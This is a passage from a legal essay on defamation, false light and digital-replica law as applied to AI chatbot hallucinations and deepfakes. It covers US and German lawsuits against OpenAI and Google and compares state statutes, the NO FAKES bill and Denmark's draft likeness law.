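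An unauthorised children's biography of the baseball pitcher Warren Spahn credited him with military honours he had not won. Spahn sued under New York's privacy statute because the state's courts do not recognise a separate false light tort, though false light would cover his complaint elsewhere. New York's highest court upheld his claim because the story was realistic enough for reasonable readers to believe (Peng and Lee, 2025, *Reimagining U.S. Tort Law for Deepfake Harms*).

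The Supreme Court made false light claims harder to win in *Time, Inc. v. Hill* (1967). Escaped convicts had held the Hill family hostage and released them unharmed. *Life* magazine later described a play as a re-enactment of the family's ordeal, though the convicts in the play beat the father and son. The article made the Hills look brave. The Court held that, on a matter of public interest, the family had to prove that the magazine knew the article was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. The Court had already set this standard for public officials suing for defamation.

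#### Why some states reject false light

Minnesota's Supreme Court adopted the other three privacy torts in 1998 but refused to recognise false light. Colorado's refused in 2002 and Florida's in 2008. The courts gave similar reasons. Most facts that support a false light claim also support defamation, so the extra tort adds little. Where it does add something, it may let plaintiffs avoid defamation law's protections for speakers, as Prosser feared. Reporters also find it easier to predict what will damage someone's reputation than what a jury will find highly offensive.

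John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky defend the false light tort in *A Tort for the Digital Age* (2024). Losavio reports that they find it ironic that people can sue over true statements about their private lives, yet liability for false portrayals is controversial. They suggest that false light may be exactly the kind of liability needed for injuries from digital technology.

This is indeed ironic, because the First Amendment generally protects true speech more strongly than false speech. The judges' point about overlap is also weaker when anyone can produce a convincing scene from someone else's life, since many such scenes will be offensive without harming the person's reputation. Their worry about vagueness remains, and the defence does not help the contractor in Case C, who would still lack an audience.

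### Answers that come with a warning

Chatbot makers warn users that answers may be wrong. An answer is not defamatory if a reasonable reader who has seen such a warning would not take it as a statement of fact. OpenAI won on this argument in *Walters v. OpenAI*.

Mark Walters is a radio host who campaigns for gun rights. In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a group both men had ties to. According to the ABA Journal, ChatGPT at first replied that it could not open the link. After further requests, it summarised an imaginary complaint that accused Walters of embezzlement. Riehl established within about ninety minutes that the accusation was false, and never published it.

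In May 2025 a Georgia judge, Tracie Cason, ruled for OpenAI without a trial. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes her reasoning at length. She concluded that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken ChatGPT's summary as fact without checking it, because Riehl knew that ChatGPT sometimes produced "flat-out fictional responses", had seen repeated warnings and knew that its data ended before the foundation's lawsuit began. She also found that Walters had proved neither fault nor damages, and he had conceded that he suffered no actual loss.

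According to Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025), Walters had called OpenAI "the high-tech equivalent of the neighborhood gossip", who begins by admitting that the story may not be true. The comparison is fair, because a general warning does not tell users which answers to doubt. Clay Calvert, writing for the think tank AEI, sees the ruling as beneficial because it encourages companies to be open about their products' errors. Goldman, a law professor, observes that if general warnings are enough to defeat liability, suits of this kind will fail.

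Cason did not have to go that far because Riehl had much more than a warning to make him suspicious. The user in Case C asked an ordinary question, got a plausible answer and acted on it.

#### Readers who believed the answer

Late in 2024, sales staff at Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar contractor, noticed that customers were cancelling contracts. Former customers said they had read in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit by the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. The attorney general had never sued the company. Executives found the false claim in Google's AI Overviews, summaries that its Gemini model generates above the ordinary search results. They tried Google's correction tools without success, according to Deccan Herald's *Who pays when AI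 is wrong*, and the company sued Google for defamation in March 2025.

Wolf River alleges that one customer ended a $150,000 contract even after its chief executive explained that the claims were false. Eugene Volokh, a law professor who follows these suits, considers the case considerably stronger than earlier ones because the company appears not to be a public figure and appears to have evidence of real losses. His Volokh Conspiracy post, *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026), also explains why no court had yet ruled on the merits. Google moved the case to federal court, but in January 2026 a judge there found that it had acted too late and sent the case back to Minnesota's courts. Wolf River could not have sued for false light instead, because Minnesota rejects the tort and companies generally have no right of privacy.

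In January 2026 Google argued to a federal judge in Illinois that ordinary users do not believe AI Overviews convey facts, because the overviews carry disclaimers (Mealey's *Google* (2026)). The cancelled contracts are evidence against that claim, and so is the concert that the musician Ashley MacIsaac alleges he lost after an AI Overview falsely tied him to criminal offences, as Search Engine Journal reports.

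American judges have so far left the question open in suits against Google. James Keene, a former FBI operative whose story became the television drama *Black Bird*, alleges that AI Overviews described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that Judge Thomas Durkin let part of the suit proceed in September 2026 and treated whether a disclaimer had appeared at all as a disputed fact.

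A Munich court has held Google liable for false claims in an AI Overview. In January 2026, a search for a publisher's name and the German word for a fraud scheme produced an overview that described the publisher as known for disreputable practices such as luring customers into subscription traps. The answer drew on an online warning about a different company (UTS 2026). On May 28 the court forbade Google to repeat the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. According to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*, the judges treated the overview as Google's own statement because it combined material into claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. They thought a hurried reader would take it as a complete answer and had no reason to check the links, so neither the links nor the AI label excused Google.

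The ruling is a preliminary injunction, and Google has said it will appeal (TechHelp's *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI claims*). It is less useful to an American plaintiff who wants damages, because a German court can order someone to stop repeating a falsehood without finding fault. A Frankfurt court had accepted in 2025 that Google could be liable for false overviews, but it dismissed a complaint by surgeons because the text was not false when read in full.

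Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, expects Cason's assumption about readers to become harder to sustain as people rely on these systems more. Greater accuracy could have this effect even if the warnings stay the same, because a user who has found a hundred answers correct will probably ignore the notice on the next one. A warning makes more sense as evidence of how a particular reader understood an answer than as a complete defence.

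### Fault without intention

A language model can't want to harm the contractor, but its intent is legally irrelevant because judges look for fault in people. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), Judge Adams of Delaware's Superior Court restated that when a public figure sues an institution, the individuals responsible for the publication must have known the statement was false or been reckless about whether it was. At a newspaper, those people would be the reporter and editors. No employee of a chatbot company reads an answer before the user does, so plaintiffs have to point to how staff built the system or what they did after a complaint.

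Walters took the first approach, arguing that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT knowing that it would sometimes make things up. Cason replied that this would make the company liable for every error, however careful it had been. Walters needed evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done and how OpenAI fell short, and he offered none. He also did not rebut an expert who called OpenAI's precautions industry-leading. Goldman notes that comparing OpenAI to its industry is a problem because the company is so large that it more or less sets the standard itself.

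The contractor would need an expert who could identify a precaution the defendant failed to take. For example, a company could program its chatbot to withhold any claim that a named private person has a criminal conviction unless it has found a reliable source. If competitors did this and the defendant did not, a jury could compare their practices.

#### After a complaint

In his suit against Google, the conservative activist Robby Starbuck relies on what the company's staff did after he complained. He had already sued Meta in April 2025, alleging that its chatbot falsely placed him at the January 6, 2021 riot at the US Capitol. They settled four months later, before any judge ruled on the claim, and he went on to advise Meta on bias in AI.

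Starbuck's suit against Google concerns 22 statements that he says its AI tools produced between August 14 and October 17, 2025. They include accusations of rape, a false criminal record and a story that he had shot a man in the leg. He had complained publicly about earlier falsehoods in 2023 and 2024, and he wrote to Google twice shortly before the first statement. In July 2026 Judge Adams refused to dismiss the suit. The letters might have identified the same falsehoods and reached the people able to stop them, and refusing to correct a known error can be evidence of actual malice, the legal term for knowing or reckless falsehood.

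Adams applied a low standard. To survive a motion to dismiss in Delaware, a plaintiff only has to show that success is possible. Google had also assumed, for the purposes of its motion, that AI output can be defamatory. Starbuck must now find evidence to support his claims.

Some of the plaintiff's evidence against Google is weak. He says that Google's AI admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike, and to having given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Adams would not disregard these admissions before discovery, when each side must hand over evidence. Volokh, on The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), dismisses them as red herrings. He is surely right that they have little value as proof, because a model can invent a confession as easily as a crime. But he takes seriously the allegation that Google kept publishing falsehoods after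 its executives and lawyers knew about them.

Keene says in his suit that he complained to Google in May and June 2025, and that Google privately apologised and blamed an unknown error in its AI platform. His amended complaint, filed on October 14, 2026, alleges that false statements continued into late September, but the statements had changed. In June 2026 an overview still attributed a life sentence to him, while one in September called him a "former drug-dealing kingpin". Durkin treated Keene as a limited public figure, so Keene must prove actual malice.

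Google's staff can't have known the wording of every future falsehood about Keene, and they couldn't learn from a complaint about an invented murder that "kingpin" is wrong. But someone who knows that a system keeps inventing crimes for one named man, and leaves it running unchanged, may be reckless about the next one. If a court accepted this argument, people would have a strong reason to complain early and in detail. The contractor has not complained to anyone, so he would have to prove negligence.

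### Is each answer a new publication?

American courts usually treat one edition of a newspaper as a single publication, however many people read it. A plaintiff gets one claim, and the time limit for suing runs from the first release. If someone tells the same lie in two conversations, each telling is a new publication.

A chatbot's answers are more like the conversations, because the program composes each one on request and the wording varies. On that view, every answer has its own time limit, and a company's fault depends on what its staff knew when the program produced it. Starbuck's dated list suits this approach because all 22 statements came after his letters, which lets him argue that Google knew about the problem each time. An AI Overview that Google shows in the same words to thousands of people is closer to a newspaper edition, and a court might reasonably treat it as one.

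The plaintiff also has to prove that somebody else saw the answer. If the contractor had typed in the question himself, he would have no claim over an answer only he saw. Volokh also distinguishes people whom an answer might deceive from people who already know about the error and are investigating it. Starbuck points to two strangers who asked him about statements they got from Google's AI. One of them believed he had been at the riot. Adams accepted that as enough to begin with, and Delaware law does not require proof that a reader believed the statement. Google's records, if it keeps them, would be much better evidence.

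False light requires publicity, which is hard to show when a model gives each user a separate answer. If a thousand people each receive the same invented war record in a private chat, no single answer reaches the public, yet the story is as widely known as if a magazine had printed it. The plaintiffs described here relied on defamation, so their judges did not have to decide whether to count the answers together. Doing so would make sense, since the company sent them all and the injury is the same.

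English defamation law raises the opposite problem, because a claimant must show serious harm to reputation. Tedone thinks this will be difficult when an answer reached only one person, who did not believe it. The one person who read the answer about the contractor believed it, but losing one job may not be serious enough harm.

| Suit | False claim at issue | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|
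| *Walters v. OpenAI*, Georgia | He embezzled money | Judgment for OpenAI without a trial, May 2025 |
| *Wolf River Electric v. Google*, Minnesota | The attorney general sued it over deceptive sales | Return to state court, January 2026 |
| *Starbuck v. Meta*, Delaware | He took part in the Capitol riot | Settlement, August 2025 |
| *Starbuck v. Google*, Delaware | Sexual assaults, a criminal record and a shooting, among others | Judge's refusal to dismiss, July 2026 |
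| *Keene v. Google*, federal court in Illinois | He is serving life for three murders | Amended complaint, October 2026 |
| Two publishers against Google, Munich | They run subscription traps | Injunction, May 2026; Google plans to appeal |

### Video and audio of things that never happened

Non-sexual images can also be defamatory. Suppose a rival makes an image of the contractor stripping copper from a customer's roof at night and posts it publicly without a label. Viewers would take it as a record of a theft, so the contractor has a strong defamation claim against the rival. Because the post was public, he could also claim false light in states that recognise it.

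The claim is weaker against a neighbour who shares the video believing it is real. The contractor would have to show that the neighbour was careless, while a senator in the same position would have to show that the neighbour knew the video was fake or seriously doubted that it was real. Peng and Lee add that plaintiffs often cannot identify who made an anonymous fake, let alone prove what that person knew.

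Cloned audio can do the same damage by attributing invented statements to someone. In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), a psychoanalyst accused a journalist of inventing quotations from him. The Supreme Court explained that a made-up quotation can injure a speaker by attributing a false assertion to him or by suggesting an attitude he does not hold. A fake recording of the contractor boasting that he overcharges widows would do both.

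#### The flattering fake

If the video instead shows the contractor carrying a child out of a burning house, his reputation improves, so a defamation claim fails. False light may work if the video spreads widely, but he must persuade a jury that a reasonable person would find the portrayal highly offensive. The case over Spahn's biography is a loose precedent, but jurors may still wonder why he sued over a flattering story instead of just correcting it.

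His reputation does suffer if people discover that the rescue never happened and suspect him of making the video to attract customers, although the video itself did not accuse him of fraud. If a ladder manufacturer uses the clip in an advertisement, he has a straightforward appropriation claim, whatever viewers think of him.

Without false light, the contractor may have no tort claim over a flattering video that its maker posts for fun. Legislators can't easily fill the gap by banning false depictions in general. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law against lying about one's military honours. Peng and Lee cite it for the principle that the First Amendment can protect even knowing falsehoods.

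#### Satire

In a third video, the contractor tiles a roof with gold bars while singing about his customers' savings. No reasonable viewer would think this really happened, so the video supports neither defamation nor false light, however cruel it is. The preacher Jerry Falwell lost his libel claim against *Hustler* magazine on this ground before the Supreme Court took up his emotional distress claim. The magazine had printed a mock advertisement about drunken preaching and sex with his mother, and the jury found that nobody would understand it as fact, as Calvert recounts for AEI. OpenAI's lawyers made the same argument in *Walters*, although ChatGPT's output in that case was not a joke.

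Satire can be protected even if it fools some people. In *New Times v. Isaacks* (2004), the Texas Supreme Court ruled for a Dallas newspaper that had invented a story, which some readers believed, about officials jailing a six-year-old over a book report on *Where the Wild Things Are*. The judges asked how a reasonable reader would take the whole article, including its absurd details. They also required the officials to show that the publisher knew readers would take the story as fact, or recklessly ignored that possibility. For satire of public figures, it isn't enough to show that the writer knew the events were invented, because that is true of all satirists.

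Realistic fakes make this test harder to apply. A satirical article can become more ridiculous until the reader catches on, but a ten-second clip of a senator taking a bribe in an ordinary office contains no such clue. Even if its maker calls it satire, a court will still ask what a reasonable viewer would have understood. If the clip shows something plainly impossible, such as a talking horse handing over the money, the claim fails, and the senator's public position further strengthens the maker's defence.

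## Statutes on digital replicas and the right of publicity

When no tort fully fits an incident, the next step is to check whether a statute provides a better category. In *Deepfake Torts*, Kadri and West (2025) surveyed the deepfake laws that all fifty American states had enacted or proposed. Some punish the maker, some let the victim sue, and some do both. Kadri and West found that legislators often build these laws from parts of existing torts.

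Digital replica statutes that borrow from the privacy torts give victims a familiar kind of lawsuit, but it has the usual difficulties. The maker of a fake may be anonymous, copies can spread faster than anyone can sue over them, and some of the harm falls on the public rather than on any one plaintiff. Legislators have therefore changed some of the rules they borrow, including who may sue, what the defendant must have known and what he must pay. Tennessee, for example, lets a record company sue over a singer's voice, and a bill in Congress would give victims a quick way to learn who posted a fake.

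### Four states and a federal bill

Apart from the laws on sexual images, most statutes on digital replicas extend the right of publicity. The Tennessee General Assembly's *Public Chapter No. 588* (2024), known as the ELVIS Act, amended a 1984 publicity law and took effect in July 2024. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0836* followed, taking effect on January 1, 2025.

California and New York each have separate provisions for living and dead people. In California, SB 1111 amends section 3344 of the Civil Code, which covers the living. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on September 30, 2026, and on the usual timetable it takes effect on January 1, 2027. GovBuddy's *SB 1111* (2026) reprints the text. A 2024 law, AB 1836, added replicas of dead people to section 3344.1. In New York, sections 50 and 51 of the Civil Rights Law, which the two voice actors used against Lovo, cover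 the living, and section 50-f covers the dead. The New York State Senate's *S. 8391* (2025) rewrote section 50-f in December 2025.

The federal bill, the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), S. 4591, is not law. The tables give its terms as the Senate Judiciary Committee amended them in June 2026.

| Law | Who is protected | Is commercial use required? | Are toolmakers liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
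| Tennessee, ELVIS Act | Anyone, living or dead | Apparently for pictures, but not for voices | Yes, if the tool's primary purpose is to produce a particular person's photograph, voice or likeness |
| California, section 3344 | Living people | Yes | No separate rule |
| California, section 3344.1 | Dead people whose identity had commercial value | Not for replicas in films, shows or recordings | No separate rule |
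| Illinois, Right of Publicity Act | Anyone, living or dead | Not for replicas in video or sound recordings | Only for knowingly helping someone else's violation |
| New York, sections 50 and 51 | Living people | Yes | No separate rule |
| New York, section 50-f | Dead New Yorkers whose identity had commercial value; for replicas, dead performers | Unclear for replicas; otherwise yes | No separate rule |
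| NO FAKES bill | Anyone, living or dead | No | Yes, if the tool is mainly for copying specifically identified people, or someone markets it that way |

| Law | Can the right be licensed or sold? | After death | Main exceptions | Damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee, ELVIS Act | Both | 10 years, then for as long as commercial use continues | News, comment, satire, biography and fleeting uses, as far as the First Amendment protects them | Actual damages and profits, with no minimum |
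| California, section 3344 | Licensed by consent; no rule on sale | Ends | News, sport, political campaigns | Actual damages or $750, whichever is greater, plus profits |
| California, section 3344.1 | Both | 70 years | News, satire, biography | For a replica, actual damages or $10,000, whichever is greater |
| Illinois, Right of Publicity Act | Both | 50 years | News, political campaigns, satire, biography | Actual damages and profits, or $1,000, whichever is greater |
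| New York, sections 50 and 51 | Licensed by written consent | Ends | News and art, through court decisions | Actual damages, and punitive damages for knowing use |
| New York, section 50-f | Both | 40 years | News, political campaigns, satire, biography | Actual damages or $2,000, whichever is greater, plus profits |
| NO FAKES bill | Licensed for up to 10 years at a time; no sale until death | 10 years, renewable up to 70 | News, satire, biography, fleeting uses | A fixed sum, or actual damages and profits if greater |

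Section 3344 already covered a person's "voice", and SB 1111 makes clear that this includes a computer-made replica, so the narrator in Case B would no longer have to argue the point from *Midler*. A court can also order a defendant to withdraw a replica within two business days. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1111* quotes the bill's author, who complained that the lack of a law on the creation of deepfake images without consent "leaves victims with no remedy". But the legislature kept the rule that the defendant must have used the replica on goods or to advertise or sell something, and most harassing fakes aren't used to sell anything. SB 1111 also extends California's crimes of false impersonation to replicas, but only where the user intends to impersonate someone, and a man who labels his fake probably has no such intent. Another California bill,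 the Digital Dignity Act, would have added a further section on personal rights, but it stalled in a Senate committee in May 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1142* (2026).

New York's amendment changed both the scope of its rule and the theory behind it. Under the old section 50-f, a film producer could use a digital replica of a dead performer without permission if the credits carried a conspicuous disclaimer. The wrong lay in misleading the public about authorisation, much as false light depends on a false impression. The amendment deleted the disclaimer provision, so a producer who knowingly uses an unauthorised replica is now liable even with a disclaimer, which is closer to appropriation. The change helps few families, however. Skadden's *Two Newly Enacted New York Laws Will Regulate Certain AI-Generated Images* (2026) explains that a "deceased performer" must have regularly acted,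 sung, danced or played an instrument for a living.

The drafters also left in place an older subdivision that limits liability under the whole section to uses connected with products, services or advertising, as the current text in Public.Law's *N.Y. Civil Rights Law Section 50-F* shows. A studio that puts a dead actor's replica in a feature film can argue that the film is none of these. A court would have to decide whether the legislature meant to remove most of the protection it had just added.

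A companion New York law requires advertisers to disclose synthetic performers in advertisements shown to New Yorkers. It took effect on June 9, 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Legislation Requires Disclosure on AI Generated Performers in Advertising*. This consumer-protection rule creates no claim for someone whose face an advertiser has copied.

Illinois kept part of the older concern with deception, since its definition of a digital replica requires that a reasonable person would believe the result is the individual being imitated. The replica must also be in a sound recording or an audiovisual work, so a still image may fall outside the law, however realistic it is. On that reading, the law would exclude most nudified photographs but cover a video made from the same source photograph.

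#### Tennessee's definitions

Tennessee's definition of "voice" includes imitations that the California, New York and federal definitions of a digital replica exclude. The ELVIS Act defines "voice" as a sound that people can readily identify with a particular individual, whether it contains the person's actual voice or a simulation. The definition doesn't mention commerce or computers, so Dickinson Wright's *Suspicious Minds* points out that it may cover human imitators, including cover bands. Ula Hedwig's imitation of Bette Midler would fit it. The other three definitions all require something computer-generated, so under them Midler would still need the judge-made claim she won in 1988.

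The legislature kept a narrower definition of "likeness" from 1984. The Right of Publicity Roadmap's *Redline Elvis Act* (2024), a marked-up text on a website that Rothman runs, shows that the term still means "the use of an image of an individual for commercial purposes". A new clause makes anyone liable who knowingly makes an unauthorised "voice or likeness" available to the public. Under the Act's definitions, this clause covers any cloned voice but only commercial images. Wilson Sonsini's *The ELVIS Act*, a law firm's commentary, warns that even non-commercial deepfakes could lead to liability, which is a safe reading for audio but a doubtful one for images.

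The redline also shows a change to the exceptions. The old law exempted uses in news, public affairs and sports broadcasts outright. The new list is longer and includes satire and parody, but it applies only "to the extent such use is protected by the First Amendment". A satirist who relies on the list must therefore win the same constitutional argument he would have needed to win without it. In Tennessee, an unauthorised use is also a misdemeanour.

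### The NO FAKES Act

The NO FAKES Act has appeared four times in about three years, counting a 2023 discussion draft (Manatt, *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*, 2026). Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, introduced the latest version on May 20, 2026 with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, and fourteen other senators, for a total of eight from each party. The Judiciary Committee advanced it on June 18 by a unanimous voice vote, according to Donaldson (2026) of Holland & Knight.

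The bill has not advanced since then. On September 30, Blackburn tried to pass it through a procedure that lets the Senate approve a bill without a recorded vote if no member objects. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reports that Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, was the only senator to object. The bill can still pass, but without a deal the majority leader would have to spend scarce floor time on debate and a vote. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

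The bill would give every individual a federal right to authorise digital replicas of their voice or appearance. It defines a replica as a newly created, highly realistic, computer-generated representation that people can readily identify as the individual. This covers performances that never took place and genuine recordings or pictures whose "fundamental character" has been materially altered. Anyone who makes a replica available to the public would be liable if they know it is unauthorised or deliberately avoid finding out. A notice that the replica is unauthorised or AI-generated would not be a defence.

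The committee added a rule on accidental resemblance, which matters for disputes like David Greene's. A defendant escapes liability if the resemblance is "purely coincidental" and the person it resembles either has no public recognition or has a voice or face without commercial value. The rule protects a developer whose synthetic voice happens to sound like an unknown accountant, but not if it happens to sound like a famous broadcaster. The developer could still argue that it lacked the required knowledge, but that defence weakens if it keeps offering the voice after the broadcaster complains. *Midler* gives developers more protection against claims over accidental resemblance because it requires deliberate imitation.

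#### What a defendant would pay

A plaintiff can claim fixed sums set by the bill without proving any loss, or recover her actual damages plus the defendant's profits from the replica if that total is higher. A court may add punitive damages for malicious or knowing violations, and must award a winning plaintiff her reasonable attorney's fees.

| Defendant | For an unauthorised replica | For a forbidden tool |
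|---|---|---|
| An individual | $5,000 per work | $5,000 per product or service |
| A company that is not an online service | $25,000 per work | $25,000 per product or service |
| An online service that has tried in good faith to follow the removal rules | $25,000 per work | $25,000 per product or service |
| An online service that has not | $5,000 per display, copy, transmission or instance, up to $750,000 per work | $750,000 per product or service |

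Only an online service that has made no good-faith effort pays by the copy, at $5,000 each up to a cap of $750,000. It would reach the cap at 150 copies, but fewer may be enough because the bill also counts displays and transmissions. If a court treated each viewing as a display, a single upload would reach the cap at its 150th viewing.

An individual owes a fixed $5,000 per work, however many people see it. A student would owe $5,000 for one fake video that a million people watch, but $50,000 for ten different videos that nobody watches. The number of works is a poor guide to the injury, so a victim of one widely seen fake would do better to prove her actual damages.

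#### Which state laws would survive

The bill would displace state claims about digital replicas in expressive works, such as films and songs. It would exempt state laws that existed on January 2, 2025, which covers Illinois's act, in effect since the day before, and Tennessee's, in effect since the previous summer. New York rewrote its rule on dead performers eleven months after the cut-off, so a court might hold that the federal law replaces the new rule. The court would then have to decide whether the earlier, weaker rule with the disclaimer comes back into force. SB 1111 also came too late for the exemption, but it mostly concerns advertising and merchandise, which are not the main areas where the bill would displace state law. State laws on sexually explicit and election-related replicas would survive whatever their date.

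### Cases A and B under two statutes

Suppose first that both incidents took place in Tennessee. The colleague in Case A, whose co-worker showed two friends a labelled nude of her, has a weak claim under the ELVIS Act. The Act's advertising rule doesn't apply because he advertised nothing. A claim under the rule on making a likeness available to the public faces two obstacles, because he showed the picture to only two people and the Act defines "likeness" in commercial terms. Posting the picture online would remove only the first obstacle. She could argue that the Act gives everyone a property right in their likeness "in any medium in any manner" and makes profit irrelevant to liability. A sympathetic judge might accept this argument, but would have to give the commercial definition less weight.

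The makers of the app that produced the nude probably escape liability too. They could argue that the app undresses whomever the user chooses, so its primary purpose is not to produce a "particular, identifiable individual's" likeness. The colleague could answer that every picture it produces shows a particular person. The wording allows either reading, though the first fits "particular" better.

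In Case B, the mattress advertiser is liable under two of the Act's rules. It knowingly used the narrator's voice to advertise a product, and it made that voice available to the public without her authorisation. She needn't be famous, but she has to show that the voice is readily identifiable as hers, and the client who recognised her is good evidence. The Act has no minimum award, however, and provides attorney's fees only for members of the armed forces. If her usual fee was $2,000 and the lost client was worth $8,000, she could claim $10,000 plus whatever share of the mattress profits she could trace to her voice, which might be less than her lawyer's fees.

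Suppose that Congress had passed the NO FAKES Act in its June form before either incident. The nude would be a replica, because the app materially altered a genuine picture of the colleague, and the printed words "AI fake" would be no defence. This would remove the uncertainty over labels that Sobel found in the bans on sexual images. But the bill covers replicas that someone displays or distributes to the public, and showing the picture to two friends on a phone probably doesn't count as either. If the man had posted the picture, he would owe at least $5,000 and her attorney's fees. The app would probably still escape liability, since the bill's rule on tools refers to "a specifically identified individual", which is clearer than Tennessee's wording and harder for her to interpret broadly.

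The narrator does much better. The advertiser is a company but not an online service, so it owes her a fixed $25,000 for the commercial, or $75,000 if it made three different ones with her voice. The fixed sum does not depend on how many stations broadcast the commercial. Because she lost $10,000, the $25,000 is the larger award unless she can trace more than $15,000 of profit to the clone. She also recovers her attorney's fees.

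Her publisher might also sue. The bill defines a sound recording artist as anyone who performs in sound recordings for a living, which seems to include an audiobook narrator. It also allows suits by a company with an exclusive licence to distribute the artist's recorded performances. The bill has no rule for cases where she wants to accept an apology and the publisher wants damages.

### Dignity or property

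Both statutes give the colleague little protection, partly because their drafters started from a right designed for people who sell their fame. Goodyear wants courts to restore the right's original concern with dignity and would drop the commercial-use requirement. The colleague would then have the same basic claim as an actor whose face appears on a cereal box without permission.

His proposal would close the largest gap in the state laws. Illinois and the federal bill already go part of the way, since neither requires a commercial use for most replicas. But dropping the requirement would not be enough, because publicity laws mostly base damages on lost fees and the defendant's profits, and the colleague's case involves neither. She needs compensation for distress, as Waits received for his hurt feelings. Courts would also need another way to keep the right from covering every unwelcome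 depiction. The commercial limit does this now, crudely, because the First Amendment allows more regulation of advertising than of other speech. Courts could instead use Sobel's idea of a highly offensive use, though it would bring back the objection that they shouldn't punish speech for being offensive.

Rothman warns that if control over a person's replica is property that others can acquire, a record company or studio may end up deciding what the person appears to say and sing. The statute would then permit the deceptively authorised fakes described earlier.

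Tennessee's law is the most exposed to this criticism because it makes the right freely assignable. A singer could sell all control over her voice for life. Under the NO FAKES bill, she could only license it, and the committee added a bar on involuntary transfers, so her creditors could not take it in bankruptcy. A licence would last at most ten years, and she would have to sign it herself. A child's licence would last at most five years and end at eighteen, and a court would have to approve it, which would guard against parents who sign too readily.

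These protections still permit broad licences. Suppose a singer signs an exclusive ten-year licence at twenty that describes the intended uses as "new musical recordings and related promotion". A judge may find that description reasonably specific. If so, the company could release songs she has never heard, in her voice, until she is thirty, and authorise others to do the same. If the terms allowed, it could keep selling existing replicas after the licence expired. The bill also waives the time limits and the requirement to describe uses where a collective bargaining agreement covers replicas, so many actors' protection depends on the terms their union negotiated.

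California has tried to control licensing through contract law. Jasnow explains in *California Governor Signs 18 AI Bills into Law* that AB 2602 sets stricter requirements for contracts that authorise replicas of performers, including a reasonably specific description of the uses. But a vague clause becomes unenforceable only if the replica replaces work the performer would have done in person and she had neither a lawyer nor a union to represent her, so a performer with a careless lawyer is still bound. Fenwick's *California’s New AI Laws Limit Uses of Digital Likeness* reports that Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, who leads the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, praised the law for putting "strong guardrails around licensing". The union wants its members to be able to sell replicas on good terms. Rothman doubts that good terms are enough when the buyer can make a person appear to say things she never approved,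 and the example of the singer supports her. Requiring approval for each new performance would meet most of her concern but make licences worth less.

### Satire and political speech

Cruz and the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, oppose the federal bill because they fear it would suppress satire and political speech. Blackburn responds that the bill targets exploitation. In announcing it, its sponsors said that AI should not give scammers and predators "a free pass" (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, 2026). They can also point to the bill's exclusions for news, documentaries, criticism, satire and parody.

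The federal bill's exclusions are fairly broad, but a satirist can't be sure in advance that one applies. The satire must be "bona fide" and the use of the replica must be consistent with the public interest, and a judge who disliked the satire might decide that it failed both tests. The exclusion for biographical works doesn't apply if the work gives a false impression that the person took part. Illinois, California and New York all expressly exempt political campaigns. The federal bill doesn't, so a campaign that uses a replica of its opponent would have to argue that it is engaged in commentary or criticism. That is an improvement for most victims of election fakes, but it is presumably one of Cruz's objections to the bill.

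The removal procedure supports the objection more strongly than the exclusions do. Online platforms would have to take down unlicensed replicas, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). A platform protects itself from liability by removing the material as soon as feasible after receiving a proper notice, and a site that mainly hosts users' uploads must also remove later exact copies. A platform that wrongly leaves a replica up faces at least $25,000 in liability, unless it had reasonable grounds to think the material was not a replica. The bill imposes no penalty for wrongly removing a parody.

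A satirist who wants a removed video restored must send a counter-notice with a signature witnessed by a notary, give a contact address and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court. The platform may then restore the video but doesn't have to, and it must wait at least fourteen days. A parody removed two weeks before an election would therefore stay down until after the vote. The person who complained could also obtain a subpoena for the satirist's identity from a court clerk, who must issue it if the papers are in order, without a judge first considering whether the video was lawful satire.

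Under the bill, someone who knowingly misrepresents a video in a notice owes at least $25,000, and failing to consider in good faith whether the video is satire counts as knowing misrepresentation. This should deter a politician's lawyers from sending notices in bulk. It does not deter people who send mistaken notices in good faith, and people often make such mistakes about jokes at their own expense.

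So Cruz and FIRE have a good argument against this procedure, but not against a right over replicas. Senators could require a judge to approve subpoenas, exempt political campaigns as three states do, or make platforms restore material when nobody sues. None of these changes would hurt the narrator in Case B. Requiring a judge's approval would delay victims of anonymous sexual fakes, who have the best claim to a quick subpoena, so it might be sensible to exempt such images from that requirement. The bill already treats these images separately by denying its exclusions to replicas that depict sexually explicit conduct.

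### Denmark and China

Other countries have addressed the same problem without starting from the right of publicity. The likeness law that Denmark's government drafted in 2025 would use the Copyright Act to protect everyone, famous or not. People could demand the removal of realistic digital imitations of their appearance or voice shared without their consent. Satire and parody would be exempt, and protection would last until fifty years after death. This resembles the NO FAKES bill more than traditional copyright, since the person need not have created anything.

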